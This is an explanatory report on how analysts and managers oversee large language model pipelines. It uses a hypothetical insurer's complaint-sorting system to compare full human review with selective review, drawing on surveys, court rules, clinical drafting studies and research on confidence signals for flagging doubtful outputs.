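# Human oversight of large language model pipelines: what analysts check and what managers decide

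## What a language model pipeline is and who oversees which part

A language model pipeline is a fixed series of steps in which software prepares an input, sends it to a large language model, tests the answer and passes it on for use. A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that replies to text with text. Companies and public bodies use pipelines to read documents, sort requests, pull figures out of reports and draft replies. The models make mistakes, which tend to be fluently worded, so organisations put people in charge of the results. Their work is called human oversight, and it covers quite different jobs. An analyst who rewrites an instruction, a clerk who corrects a wrong answer and a director who refuses to renew a supplier's contract may all be overseeing the same pipeline.

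### One complaint, step by step

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 complaints a month. Its pipeline assigns each one a category (billing, delay, refused claim and so on) and marks whether a refund may be due. It gets 4% of complaints wrong, or 400 a month.

The example is realistic. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, collected answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the results, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 64% of the reported uses were internal, including document analysis and data extraction.

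Suppose a customer emails her insurer to say that she cancelled her car insurance in March but the insurer took another payment in April. Before anything reaches the language model, software extracts the text of her email, removes the signature, looks up her policy number and adds the cancellation date from the insurer's records. Errors can occur even at this stage. If the lookup fails, the model receives the email text without that date.

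The next part is the prompt, the written instruction sent to the model with each complaint. An analyst wrote it, and it stays the same for all 10,000 complaints unless somebody changes it. It contains the categories and their definitions, the rule for refunds, a few worked examples and the required answer format.

The software then sends the prompt and the complaint to the model, usually over the internet to a supplier that charges by the amount of text. The model returns something like "billing, refund possible". It may give two different answers if the same complaint is sent twice, which makes a pipeline awkward to test the way programmers test ordinary software.

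Software then checks that the category is on the list and that the refund field has an entry. If either check fails, the software repeats the call or hands the complaint to a person. Such checks catch answers in the wrong form, but they miss answers like "delay, no refund", which has the right form and is wrong. We assume that all of the insurer's 400 errors are of that sort.

In human review, a reviewer reads the complaint next to the answer and accepts or changes the answer. Two rates describe how well reviewers do this. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they correct. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that they wrongly reject or change. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers saw everything, caught 60% of the errors and spoiled 1% of the right answers. They would correct 240 of the 400 errors, leaving 160, and turn 96 of the 9,600 right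 answers into wrong ones, so 256 wrong answers would still go out.

In the last stage, the insurer uses the results. The category determines which team receives the complaint, and the refund mark starts a calculation of what the insurer owes. A wrong category probably delays the complaint by a day or two, but the insurer may never discover a missed refund, because a customer who hears nothing back may give up.

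The 4% figure is given in this invented example, but a real insurer has to estimate it, normally from an audit sample, which is a set of outputs that it draws at random and checks carefully. The estimate depends on agreement about what counts as wrong. Suppose a customer cancelled by telephone, the policy requires written notice, and the payment went out anyway. Two experienced complaints handlers could disagree about whether a refund may be due. This is an ambiguous case, meaning an input for which a reasonable person could defend more than one answer, or which the instructions do not settle. Rereading the model's output will not resolve the disagreement, so somebody has to make a rule, which should then go in the prompt.

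### Who decides what

Organisations use the terms "analyst" and "manager" loosely. In this report, an analyst is anyone on the technical or specialist staff who writes prompts, studies failures or checks outputs, including a complaints handler who reviews answers for an hour each morning. A manager is anyone who makes decisions about the budget, acceptable risk, legal compliance or the choice of supplier. A compliance officer can therefore be a manager even if nobody reports to her.

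The table sets out a typical division of labour for the insurer. The intervals are illustrative.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | On what information | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Analyst | Wrong outputs, remarks from the staff who use them, test results | Weekly at first, later when a new kind of error turns up |
| Ruling on an ambiguous case | Subject specialist; a manager if much money or a legal point hangs on it | The complaint, the policy terms, earlier rulings | Whenever a reviewer raises one, perhaps daily |
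| What is tested | Analysts and subject specialists, with managers asking for a figure they can follow | Past errors, the kinds of complaint that cost most | At launch and at each change of prompt or model |
| Tolerable error rate | Manager responsible for complaints | Measured error rate, cost of a missed or mistaken refund | At launch, then yearly |
| Spending limit | Manager who holds the budget | Supplier's prices, reviewers' hours, expected savings | Yearly, sooner if volume jumps |
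| Legal sign-off | Compliance officer or lawyer | Description of the pipeline, the data in it, the supplier's contract, review records | Before launch and at each major change |
| Choice of supplier | Procurement and senior management, after analysts compare models | Test results, price, contract terms | Every year or two, or when a supplier withdraws a model |
| Power to stop the pipeline | A manager on paper; in practice often unclear | Error reports, sudden shifts in the outputs | Rarely, but then within hours |

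Official guidance divides the work in roughly the same way. *Appendix A*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists who does what around an AI system. It assigns procurement to people with financial, legal or policy authority, and governance to management, senior leadership and the board. Domain experts, who know the field in which the system works, help design it and interpret its outputs. The people who monitor the system include operators, domain experts, compliance staff and management. NIST also says that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it, which small teams will find hard to arrange.

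The work of analysts and managers overlaps in decisions about testing. Analysts compare prompts and models on a test set, a fixed collection of inputs with agreed answers, and somebody has to choose what goes into it and what to score. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. One, a researcher at a large maker of case management software, had called a meeting to settle what the team meant by "evaluation". She found that the designers and product managers meant the user's experience, while the engineers meant something else. The team chose "groundedness", whether an answer is based on the customer's own documents, because product managers could understand it and it was the measure the others rejected least.

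She also asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the scores were bad, and nobody answered. This is one participant's account of one team, but it is why the entry in the table's last row is vague. A tolerable error rate means little if no one has agreed what to do when errors exceed it. Regulators have begun to raise this issue. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) wants oversight to be proportionate to risk and properly documented, and according to DLA Piper, its checklist covers whether operators have authority to override or suspend automated outputs.

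Job titles are a poor guide to who oversees which part of a pipeline. The 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed were researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) draws on interviews with five people who refine language model applications, such as call-centre classification. They include data scientists, software engineers, product managers and AI researchers. In small firms, the same person can be both analyst and reviewer. One of the 19, a designer at a company of fewer than five people, ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, read the results aloud and marked each prompt out of ten in what she called a gigantic spreadsheet.

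### The division of labour inside one project

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) draws on direct observation, so it does not rely only on people's recollections of who did what. For 12 weeks between June and August 2025, Szymanski worked inside a team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. She logged about 71 hours of observation and interviewed the developers and the experts.

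The development team consisted of a project manager with a background in user experience, a technical lead and a software engineer. A scholar from the university's teaching centre (the "primary stakeholder" in the study) set the vision and the requirements. The centre's teaching consultants, as the domain experts, supplied example conversations and described what good advice looked like.

The developers needed grading criteria for a model judge, a language model that grades the outputs of a language model. They first drafted the criteria on their own from best-practice material online, but the result was generic. They then ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who rewrote the criteria in more descriptive language. Several experts found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. The experts also could not immediately see how changing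 a criterion affected the judge's scores, so most of their edits were minor.

Then the team asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers. For each conversation, an expert had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over the grading. They reasoned that they had learned from the workshops roughly how an expert would judge.

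The developers may have been right that they could stand in for experts, but they made that decision themselves, and it left the people who built the system grading it, which is close to what NIST advises against. Nobody planned this. The experts had other jobs, so the developers took over the work because they were available. The same could easily happen at the insurer. Senior complaints handlers might check outputs for the first month, then get bored or be called back to their usual work, leaving the analyst who wrote the prompt to judge whether it works.

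In this team, people without a management title also made managerial decisions. Recordings of real consultations would have been the best training material, but the project manager did not push for them because recording would have meant extra work on consent and might have damaged the trust between consultants and lecturers. This choice about privacy and risk determined what data the system had to learn from. The study covers one team at one university, which is a weak basis for generalising. Szymanski and colleagues left before the chatbot went into use, so the study does not cover live review, suppliers or running costs.

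A more successful example of divided roles comes from online counselling. In interviews for *LLARS* (2026), a paper about a shared workspace for writing prompts and rating outputs, six domain experts and three developers said the workspace finally let them work together instead of passing documents back and forth. They were talking about the product under study, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. Still, their complaint about passing documents fits what happened in the university workshops, where experts edited criteria in a shared file and had to wait for someone else to test them.

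### Approving each output or watching the whole

A person can oversee a pipeline in two ways. A reviewer can accept or correct each answer before any action is taken on the complaint. Alternatively, answers can go straight into use while someone monitors the overall results and steps in when they look wrong.

The usual terms for human oversight are human in the loop and human on the loop, though definitions vary. The EU's expert group on AI, whose definitions appear in *Human Agency and Oversight*, defines human in the loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which it considers "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. It defines human on the loop as the capability to intervene during design and to monitor the system in operation. The group's definition of human in the loop requires only that a person be able to intervene. A stricter definition is more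 useful for a complaints department: a human is in the loop when a person must act on an output before anyone uses it.

Supervisors and reviewers notice different errors. Suppose the insurer's pipeline normally marks 12% of complaints for a possible refund and one Tuesday marks 30%. A supervisor looking at daily totals will see that something has broken, while a reviewer reading complaints one at a time might attribute the increase to chance. But the misfiled complaint from the customer who paid for April doesn't noticeably change any total, so only someone who reads it can find the mistake.

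People seem to move from approving each action to watching as they get used to a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the tool between the user's messages). Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the tool, with experienced users monitoring actively and stepping in when needed.

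That reading is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. It applies less clearly to complaints, where a wrong refund mark produces no error message. The figures show how often people interrupted, but not whether they did so at the right moments. They also come from one supplier and one product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

### How common human checking is

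*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of working systems so far. It covers agents, systems in which a language model uses tools and carries out multistep tasks, but most of those it describes are close to pipelines. In 16 of its 20 case studies, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, which prepares requests for insurance approval, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and searches for risks, in that order.

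From April to November 2025, the researchers conducted 20 case studies based on interviews with engineers and collected 306 survey responses. They focused on the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. The two most widely repeated results are that 74% of these systems rely on human evaluation and 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

All the survey questions were optional, and the one on evaluation methods was in a second part that people saw only if they agreed to continue. Thirty-one people answered it, so the 74% figure represents 23 systems. Even if those 31 responses were a random sample of all deployed agents, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

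Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their outputs. The human group included expert review, manual checking of citations, ratings from crowds of outside reviewers, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. The 74% could therefore include a team that ran one red-teaming exercise before launch as well as a team whose experts approve every answer. A tick-all-that-apply question can't establish the abstract's claim that teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation. Sixteen of the 31 also used model-based methods such as a model judge. In the case studies, every team with a model judge paired it with human review, and some sent experts the answers that the judge scored as doubtful.

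Sixty people answered the question of how many steps a system can take before it requires "user input". That input may be only the user's next instruction, with no checking involved. The insurer's pipeline makes a single model call per complaint, so it would count as tightly bounded on this measure even if no employee ever looked at an answer.

Pan and colleagues found their case studies through professional networks and technical events, starting with large technology companies, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit, an industry meetup, an online course and on social media. They acknowledge these limits and ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Survey respondents were mostly engineers. Of the 29 who ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first and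 3% put transparency and governance first. Engineers would probably rank them this way, and the result is weak evidence of what concerns compliance officers.

In the survey, human judgement was the most common way to check quality among teams that had put a system into real use and were willing to discuss it. The case studies describe experts approving actions before they are carried out. Of 53 respondents, 79% used prompts written by hand, with or without a model's help. The survey does not report how often reviewers catch errors, so the insurer cannot use it to estimate how many of the 400 errors a reviewer would find.

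### Four views and three questions

People who agree that someone should oversee the pipeline still disagree about where the effort should go.

- Full review: a person should check every output before use, because a wrong answer often looks just like a right one.
- Selective review: people should check only the doubtful or important outputs, plus a random audit sample to estimate the error rate of the rest.
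- Work on prompts and tests: people should spend their time on the instructions and the test set, because one good correction there prevents the same error in thousands of later cases.
- Management: none of the checking is worth much unless managers give reviewers the time and authority to act on what they find, and take responsibility for compliance.

Three questions of fact divide these views.

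- How many of the wrong outputs put in front of them do reviewers catch?
- Does better-organised review, with a different choice of cases or a different way of presenting them, catch more?
- Can analysts get on with checking while managers separately settle cost and suppliers, or does each decision on price or model change what there is to check and who has time to check it?

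## The view that a person should check every output

The case for full review begins with the fact that wrong outputs can look like correct ones. When the insurer's pipeline returns "delay, no refund" for a customer who should get her money back, nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong.

Errors are also hard to predict. A model may correctly sort a long, angry complaint about three policies and then miss the refund in a two-line email. An insurer that checks only some outputs has to guess where the errors are. Automatic tests don't remove the guesswork, since the insurer's software checks only the form of an answer. A model judge can assess substance, but it is also a language model and may make the same mistake.

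Responsibility is another reason to check every output. If the customer takes her complaint further, someone at the insurer has to explain the decision, and a person who read the file can do that. The check has to happen before the output is used because the insurer may never hear of a missed refund afterwards.

### Rules that make the signatory responsible

Professional rules in medicine and law include parts of this view. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs before they affect a patient's care and always has final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. This is a statement of principle by a federation of national medical associations, not a law. It isn't entirely consistent, because its preamble accepts that AI may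 perform some well-defined tasks independently as long as a human remains accountable.

American courts can punish people who don't check. In a July order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) quoted a lawyer who had run a motion through AI without checking the citations afterwards. "I am responsible for it not being checked," he told the judge. The same judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), which took effect that December, requires everyone who helps draft a filing to certify that a person has reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy, even if someone later edited it. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* similarly requires a person responsible for the document to verify every portion that AI produced or modified.

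Other courts focus on invented cases. The federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers, and people who represent themselves, to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, the court can strike out a filing that breaks the rule, dismiss the appeal or impose a financial penalty. In New York's state courts, a rule in force since June 2026 requires lawyers to review AI-assisted papers and independently ensure that the papers contain no fabricated material, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). In Florida, a lawyer's signature on a pleading now counts as a statement that the lawyer verified the authorities in it, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics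 Watch*.

It is hard to tell how much such rules achieve. Henderson cites the French data consultant Damien Charlotin, who found that court cases involving invented citations fell worldwide in 2026. Charlotin attributes the drop to greater awareness and better models.

The American Bar Association (ABA) is more permissive. In its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, reprinted in Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, the ABA lets lawyers choose how much to review but holds them fully responsible for their work whatever they choose. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. Lawyers may not rely on the tool alone for tasks that call for professional judgement, such as advising a client.

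The argument from responsibility supports having a named person sign for the work. It gives weaker support to reading every output, since people can take responsibility for work they have only sampled. Supporters of full review also need their other argument, that the errors are unpredictable and a sample would miss them.

### A full check of one complaint

The court rules mostly specify what must be true of the finished document and leave the method to the lawyer. What a thorough check involves is easier to see in a letter than in a category, so suppose that the insurer's model now drafts replies as well. The customer who cancelled her car insurance in March, and paid again in April, gets this draft:

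> You cancelled your policy on 28 March, and we collected £46 on 3 April. Under clause 9.2 of your policy, a £25 cancellation fee applies. We will therefore refund £31 within five working days.

The reviewer starts by comparing each claim with its source. The payment record confirms the £46 and the date of 3 April, but the policy record shows that she cancelled on 18 March, not 28 March. The error doesn't change this refund, though it would if a payment had fallen between the two dates. The reviewer needs to check the insurer's own records, not only the text that the software passed to the model, because a failed lookup would put the same mistake in that text and the model's output.

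The reviewer checks the figures next. £46 less £25 is £21, so the £31 in the draft is wrong. The subtraction takes a few seconds, but the reviewer has to do it to catch the error, because £31 looks reasonable.

Then the reviewer opens the citation. A model can cite a clause that doesn't exist, which is the mistake that worries the courts. It can also cite a real clause that doesn't support the claim, and only someone who reads the clause will notice. Clause 9.2 sets a £25 cancellation fee, but only for customers in their first year, and this customer is in her third, so the refund should be £46. A reviewer who stopped after correcting the sum would have sent her a letter offering £25 too little. Reviewers can be tempted to stop there. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

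The fourth step is to look for what the draft leaves out. Near the end of her email, the customer mentioned that the April payment had overdrawn her account and that her bank had charged her £12. The draft doesn't address this, so she would have to write again even if everything in it were correct.

Next, the reviewer checks the draft against the prompt. The insurer's prompt forbids promising a payment date, because another department makes the payments, so the reviewer has to remove "within five working days". The prompt has no rule on bank charges, so the £12 is an ambiguous case that the reviewer should pass to a specialist.

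Finally, the reviewer records each correction and the reason for it, in more detail than "Letter edited." From a note such as "Applied the clause 9.2 fee to a customer in her third year," the analyst can see which instruction to rewrite, and the insurer has a record to show if the customer or a regulator later asks how it reached the figure.

### Why omissions are harder to see

A reviewer can look up a false statement such as "28 March" because it appears in the draft, but will find the missing £12 only by reading the customer's email with some idea of what a complete reply would cover. Someone who reads the draft first is likely to use the email only to confirm what the draft says.

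Drafted replies to patients show the same problem. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared replies by clinicians at a rural health system with drafts by language models. The clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models with no special adaptation did so in 2% of their drafts. But 89% of the drafts contained a medical assessment, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. A person checking a draft full of sensible medical content may not notice that the questions are missing.

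*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's press release on the study, describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer could have checked every word about diet and reflux drugs without thinking of that question.

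The gap between 36% and 2% probably overstates how much drafts leave out compared with everyday replies. For two of the three sets of messages, clinicians wrote their replies specially for the study, in a form with a separate box for each kind of content. This would have prompted them to ask more questions than a busy nurse does. The share of drafts with symptom questions also rose, to 26%, when the researchers described the desired kinds of content in the models' prompt.

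### How common full review is

In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said that employees checked 20% or less of it. Full review was much more common in business, legal and other professional services than in other industries.

McKinsey surveyed the 1,491 respondents in July 2024, so the figure is older than its publication date suggests. It also relies on respondents' descriptions of their own organisations. An executive who reports that staff review everything may know the policy but not whether anyone opens the citations.

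There seems to be no later figure. Two surveys later, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports instead on whether organisations have determined how and when outputs need a human in the loop. It lists this among the practices that companies with the largest gains from AI are more likely to follow. The question's wording already departs from full review, because it implies that some outputs don't need a human check.

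### Whether editing takes longer than writing

Going through six steps for every letter takes time, and critics of full review suspect that staff could often write the letter faster themselves. The Dartmouth study did not measure time, so it does not confirm this, although its press release states that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies. No clinician edited a draft for a real patient, because the health system did not allow the models on live messages.

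Seegmiller and colleagues began with 146,000 conversations involving 10,105 patients, each consisting of a patient's message and a clinician's written reply. They set aside 144,000 of these to train models and evaluated draft replies to 700 messages. For 300 of the messages, the researchers compared the draft with the reply the clinician had actually sent. For the other 400, 100 of which were partly synthetic, clinicians wrote replies for the study.

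A model judge then went through each clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, looking for something in the AI draft that the clinician would not have to rewrite. A sentence with no match counted as an addition that the clinician would have to make. Any draft sentences left over at the end counted as deletions. With M matches, A additions and D deletions, the score is

2M / (2M + A + D).

Suppose a doctor's reply has four sentences, the draft has eight, and two of them match. The doctor must add two sentences and delete six, so the score is 4/12, or 0.33. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this score as a 33% reduction in editing. Their headline result, a 25–26% reduction, comes from the best models' scores of 0.25 to 0.26.

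The formula measures this apparent saving against an odd baseline, in which the doctor deletes all eight of the draft's sentences and then writes four new ones. A doctor starting from a blank page would only write four sentences, whereas with the draft she writes two and deletes six.

The drafts do much worse when compared with a blank page. About 20% of the draft from the best-scoring commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched what the clinician wrote. At that rate, the clinician would keep two sentences of a ten-sentence draft and delete eight. Such a draft saves effort only if reading and deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one. That may well be true of an unnecessary pleasantry, but it is less likely for a plausible remark about a drug interaction, which the clinician may want to look up before deleting.

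The study makes it credible that editing sometimes takes longer than writing, but can't show how often. Other evidence is mixed. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says in the press release that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may be better off starting from scratch, and guesses that the real benefit begins when less than 30% needs editing. Seegmiller and colleagues also cite earlier evaluations of AI drafts in patient portals that found little time saved. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), the data come from a single health system, and the release includes no results on patients' health.

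Not all the expected edits correct errors. The researchers had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages, and treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another. The score was 0.24, about the same as for the best models. Clinicians evidently write different replies to the same patient. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, but this result suggests that newer ones might not score much higher unless they learn the particular clinician's habits.

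Supporters of full review can accept all of this and argue that if checking a draft takes longer than writing a reply, the draft is at fault and the doctor should write the reply. Burdick himself does not foresee a time when the portal can answer a patient without a clinician editing the message first. The supporters' argument is good when a professional would have written the letter anyway. It is weaker for the insurer, which introduced its pipeline so that staff would not have to work through 10,000 complaints a month. At six minutes each, full checks would take 1,000 hours a month.

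### Whether people can keep checking at scale

Hiring enough reviewers would not solve the problem if the work makes them worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, writing in a position paper about AI agents that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when the machine fails. People who approve one action after another also stop paying close attention to each one.

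They add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth outputs, which are even easier to approve without thought.

At the insurer, 24 out of 25 outputs are right, so a reviewer who has accepted several hundred in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be right. Lost practice may matter even more in the long run. Looking for omissions requires knowing what a good reply contains, and a new employee who has never handled a complaint unaided has had little chance to learn that.

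How far the argument applies to pipelines is uncertain. Much of the burden that Mitchell and colleagues describe comes from agents that take many steps quickly and leave records too long for anyone to follow, whereas the complaints reviewer has one letter and one file. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence is also indirect here, since it comes from programmers' accounts of supervising coding agents, a brain-activity study of people writing essays with AI, and older research on automation. Measured catch rates are a better test of whether pipeline reviewers still notice errors.

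Mitchell and colleagues don't conclude that people should stop overseeing. They consider testing before launch inadequate, since nobody can list everything that an agent might do, and they want employers and developers to make oversight easier to do well. Several of their proposals would suit the insurer:

- Reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's.
- Managers plant known errors among the outputs, and give a reviewer who misses them a break, different work or retraining.
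- Reviewers regularly handle cases without AI, to keep up their skills.
- Nobody who benefits from approving an output reviews it, and reviewers have no targets for volume.

Supporters of full review can adopt the whole list, and the World Medical Association already asks for periodic skills maintenance, which is similar to the third item. Recording an answer first should particularly help with omissions, because the complaints handler would read the customer's email before the draft could narrow her attention. But she would have to handle the complaint by hand and then check the draft, which uses up most of the time the pipeline was supposed to save.

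Some of the paper's other proposals count against full review. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce. They would limit what an agent may do without approval, so that people spend their attention on decisions that need judgement, and let software verify the rest. Anyone who still defends full review has to reply that the insurer should run the pipeline on only as many complaints as well-rested staff can check. A law firm that files a few briefs a month can work that way, but the insurer would have to give up much of the automation.

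## The view that people should check only doubtful cases and a random sample

Selective review would let the insurer keep most of the automation it would lose by reviewing every case. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already send doubtful answers to experts.

The approach works only if the answers marked doubtful are wrong far more often than the rest. The other answers go straight into use, so the insurer relies on a monthly audit sample to estimate how many errors it missed.

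### Three kinds of doubtful case

People use the word "ambiguous" for three different problems.

Sometimes the model's answer changes from one run to the next even though the correct answer is clear. For example, a customer might write a page and a half about her no-claims discount before mentioning that she cancelled in March and paid in April. Any handler who read to the end would mark a possible refund. The reviewer corrects the output, and the analyst adds the complaint to the test set or to the examples in the prompt.

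Sometimes the input supports several answers. A customer with two policies writes, "I stopped it in March and you're still taking money." He could mean either policy, or only the direct debit. Two careful handlers could disagree, and a third opinion wouldn't settle what he meant. The analyst should record the disagreement rather than put a single right answer in the test set. Someone should probably also ask the customer what he stopped.

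Sometimes the facts are clear but the prompt has no rule for them, as with the customer who cancelled by telephone when the policy required written notice. Correcting that one output achieves little because the same question will come up with the next telephone cancellation, so the analyst has to add a specialist's ruling to the prompt.

One way to separate the last two problems is to have the model label them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to content moderation, the work of finding posts and videos that break a platform's rules. Its prompt allows four answers: yes, no, inconclusive evidence and inconclusive definition. Cases with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, and those with an inconclusive definition go to the people who maintain the policy. The two inconclusive answers appeared in fewer than 5% of cases. They helped to predict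 which answers were wrong, but that does not show that the models gave the right reason for doubt. A model may also fail to flag a gap. For example, it could apply the ordinary refund rule to the telephone cancellation with complete confidence.

It is harder to separate a model's ignorance from real disagreement among people. If a model gives each of two categories a 50% chance, it may be predicting that handlers would split evenly, or it may have no useful information about what they would choose. The usual measure of how spread out a prediction is, called entropy, comes out the same either way. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divides it into two parts:

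total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + the model's ignorance of what people think

Asking one more expert reduces the ignorance but not the disagreement, so Lail proposes using expert time on the cases where the ignorance is greatest. The test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Lail revealed between none and ten of the labels for each pair, then used different rules to choose a tenth of the pairs for more labelling. Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty.

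But simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far did about as well. That rule wouldn't help the insurer, because new complaints have no labels. Lail's method would have to rely on how familiar each complaint is to the model, and Lail could demonstrate that part only on artificial data about dice. For now, the insurer might do better to add a menu of the three kinds of doubt next to the reviewer's correction field.

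### Signals for picking cases

The software needs a confidence score or some other signal before anyone has read the complaint. The table lists the main candidates.

| Signal | How the insurer would get it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The prompt asks the model for a number from 0 to 100 | Mistakes in general, as models often give high numbers |
| Token probability | The supplier returns the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer | Confident mistakes |
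| Agreement over repeated runs | The software sends the same complaint several times and counts the commonest answer | Mistakes the model repeats |
| Agreement between models | Two or more models sort the same complaint | Mistakes the models share |
| A judge's score | A model judge grades the answer | Mistakes the judge would also make |
| Business rule | The software picks every complaint that mentions a lawyer, say, or more than £1,000 | Errors in ordinary, cheap cases |

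A business rule selects cases by how serious a mistake would be, regardless of how likely one is. Any sensible design includes such rules, but they can't be judged by how well they find errors. The other signals can be, usually by their AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

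Token probability distinguishes correct from incorrect answers fairly well on simple factual questions. In *The First Token Knows (2026)*, three small models answered 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections. A score based on the first token of the answer had a mean AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for agreement in meaning across repeated runs, which requires several calls to the model, and 0.70 for the model's stated confidence.

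The figures are lower when the task calls for judgement. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked GPT-4-turbo which of two texts people would prefer. For chatbot answers, the AUROC was 0.64 for token probability and 0.55 for stated confidence. For summaries, it was 0.73 and 0.55. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and newer models' confidence may be a better guide to when they are wrong.

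Lail's dice experiment, run in August 2026 on GPT-5.6-terra, gives little support to the hope that a model's stated confidence will identify the doubtful cases. The model had to predict the results of 100 rolls of a three-sided die from a written description. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description didn't mention any bias, and 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted. The predictions were equally inaccurate. Presumably the model assumed the die was fair unless told it was weighted. In the test on sentence pairs, its stated confidence averaged above 90, but it predicted poorly how people would split. Dice are an unusual test, but an insurer that routed complaints by stated confidence alone would be taking a real risk.

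Agreement between a model's repeated answers is an imperfect sign that they are correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 participants in a graduate course who put each question to a model 50 times. Agreement was positively correlated with correctness in every comparison, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those agreed answers were wrong. The model's majority answer was right in 48% of all cases, and keeping only the high-agreement answers raised accuracy to just 52%.

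Sorting complaints is much easier than GPQA, so the error rate should be below 48%, but agreement can still mislead for the same reason. If the record lookup fails and the cancellation date is missing, the model can give the same wrong answer 50 times. Answers are also more likely to agree by chance when there are few options, and the refund field has only two. In Ding's data, agreement was a better guide on competition mathematics, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999 and a guessing model seldom repeats itself. Adding a second supplier's model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. In a small check, GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least among the smaller models.

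How well a judge's confidence predicts its errors also depends on the material. In *JEV-as-a-Judge (2026)*, an inexpensive judge's confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting its own errors on pairs of answers matched for style, and 0.76 in another test. On prose with no reference answer, every judge tested performed close to chance but was still confident. The drafted letters would be more like that prose than the complaint categories would.

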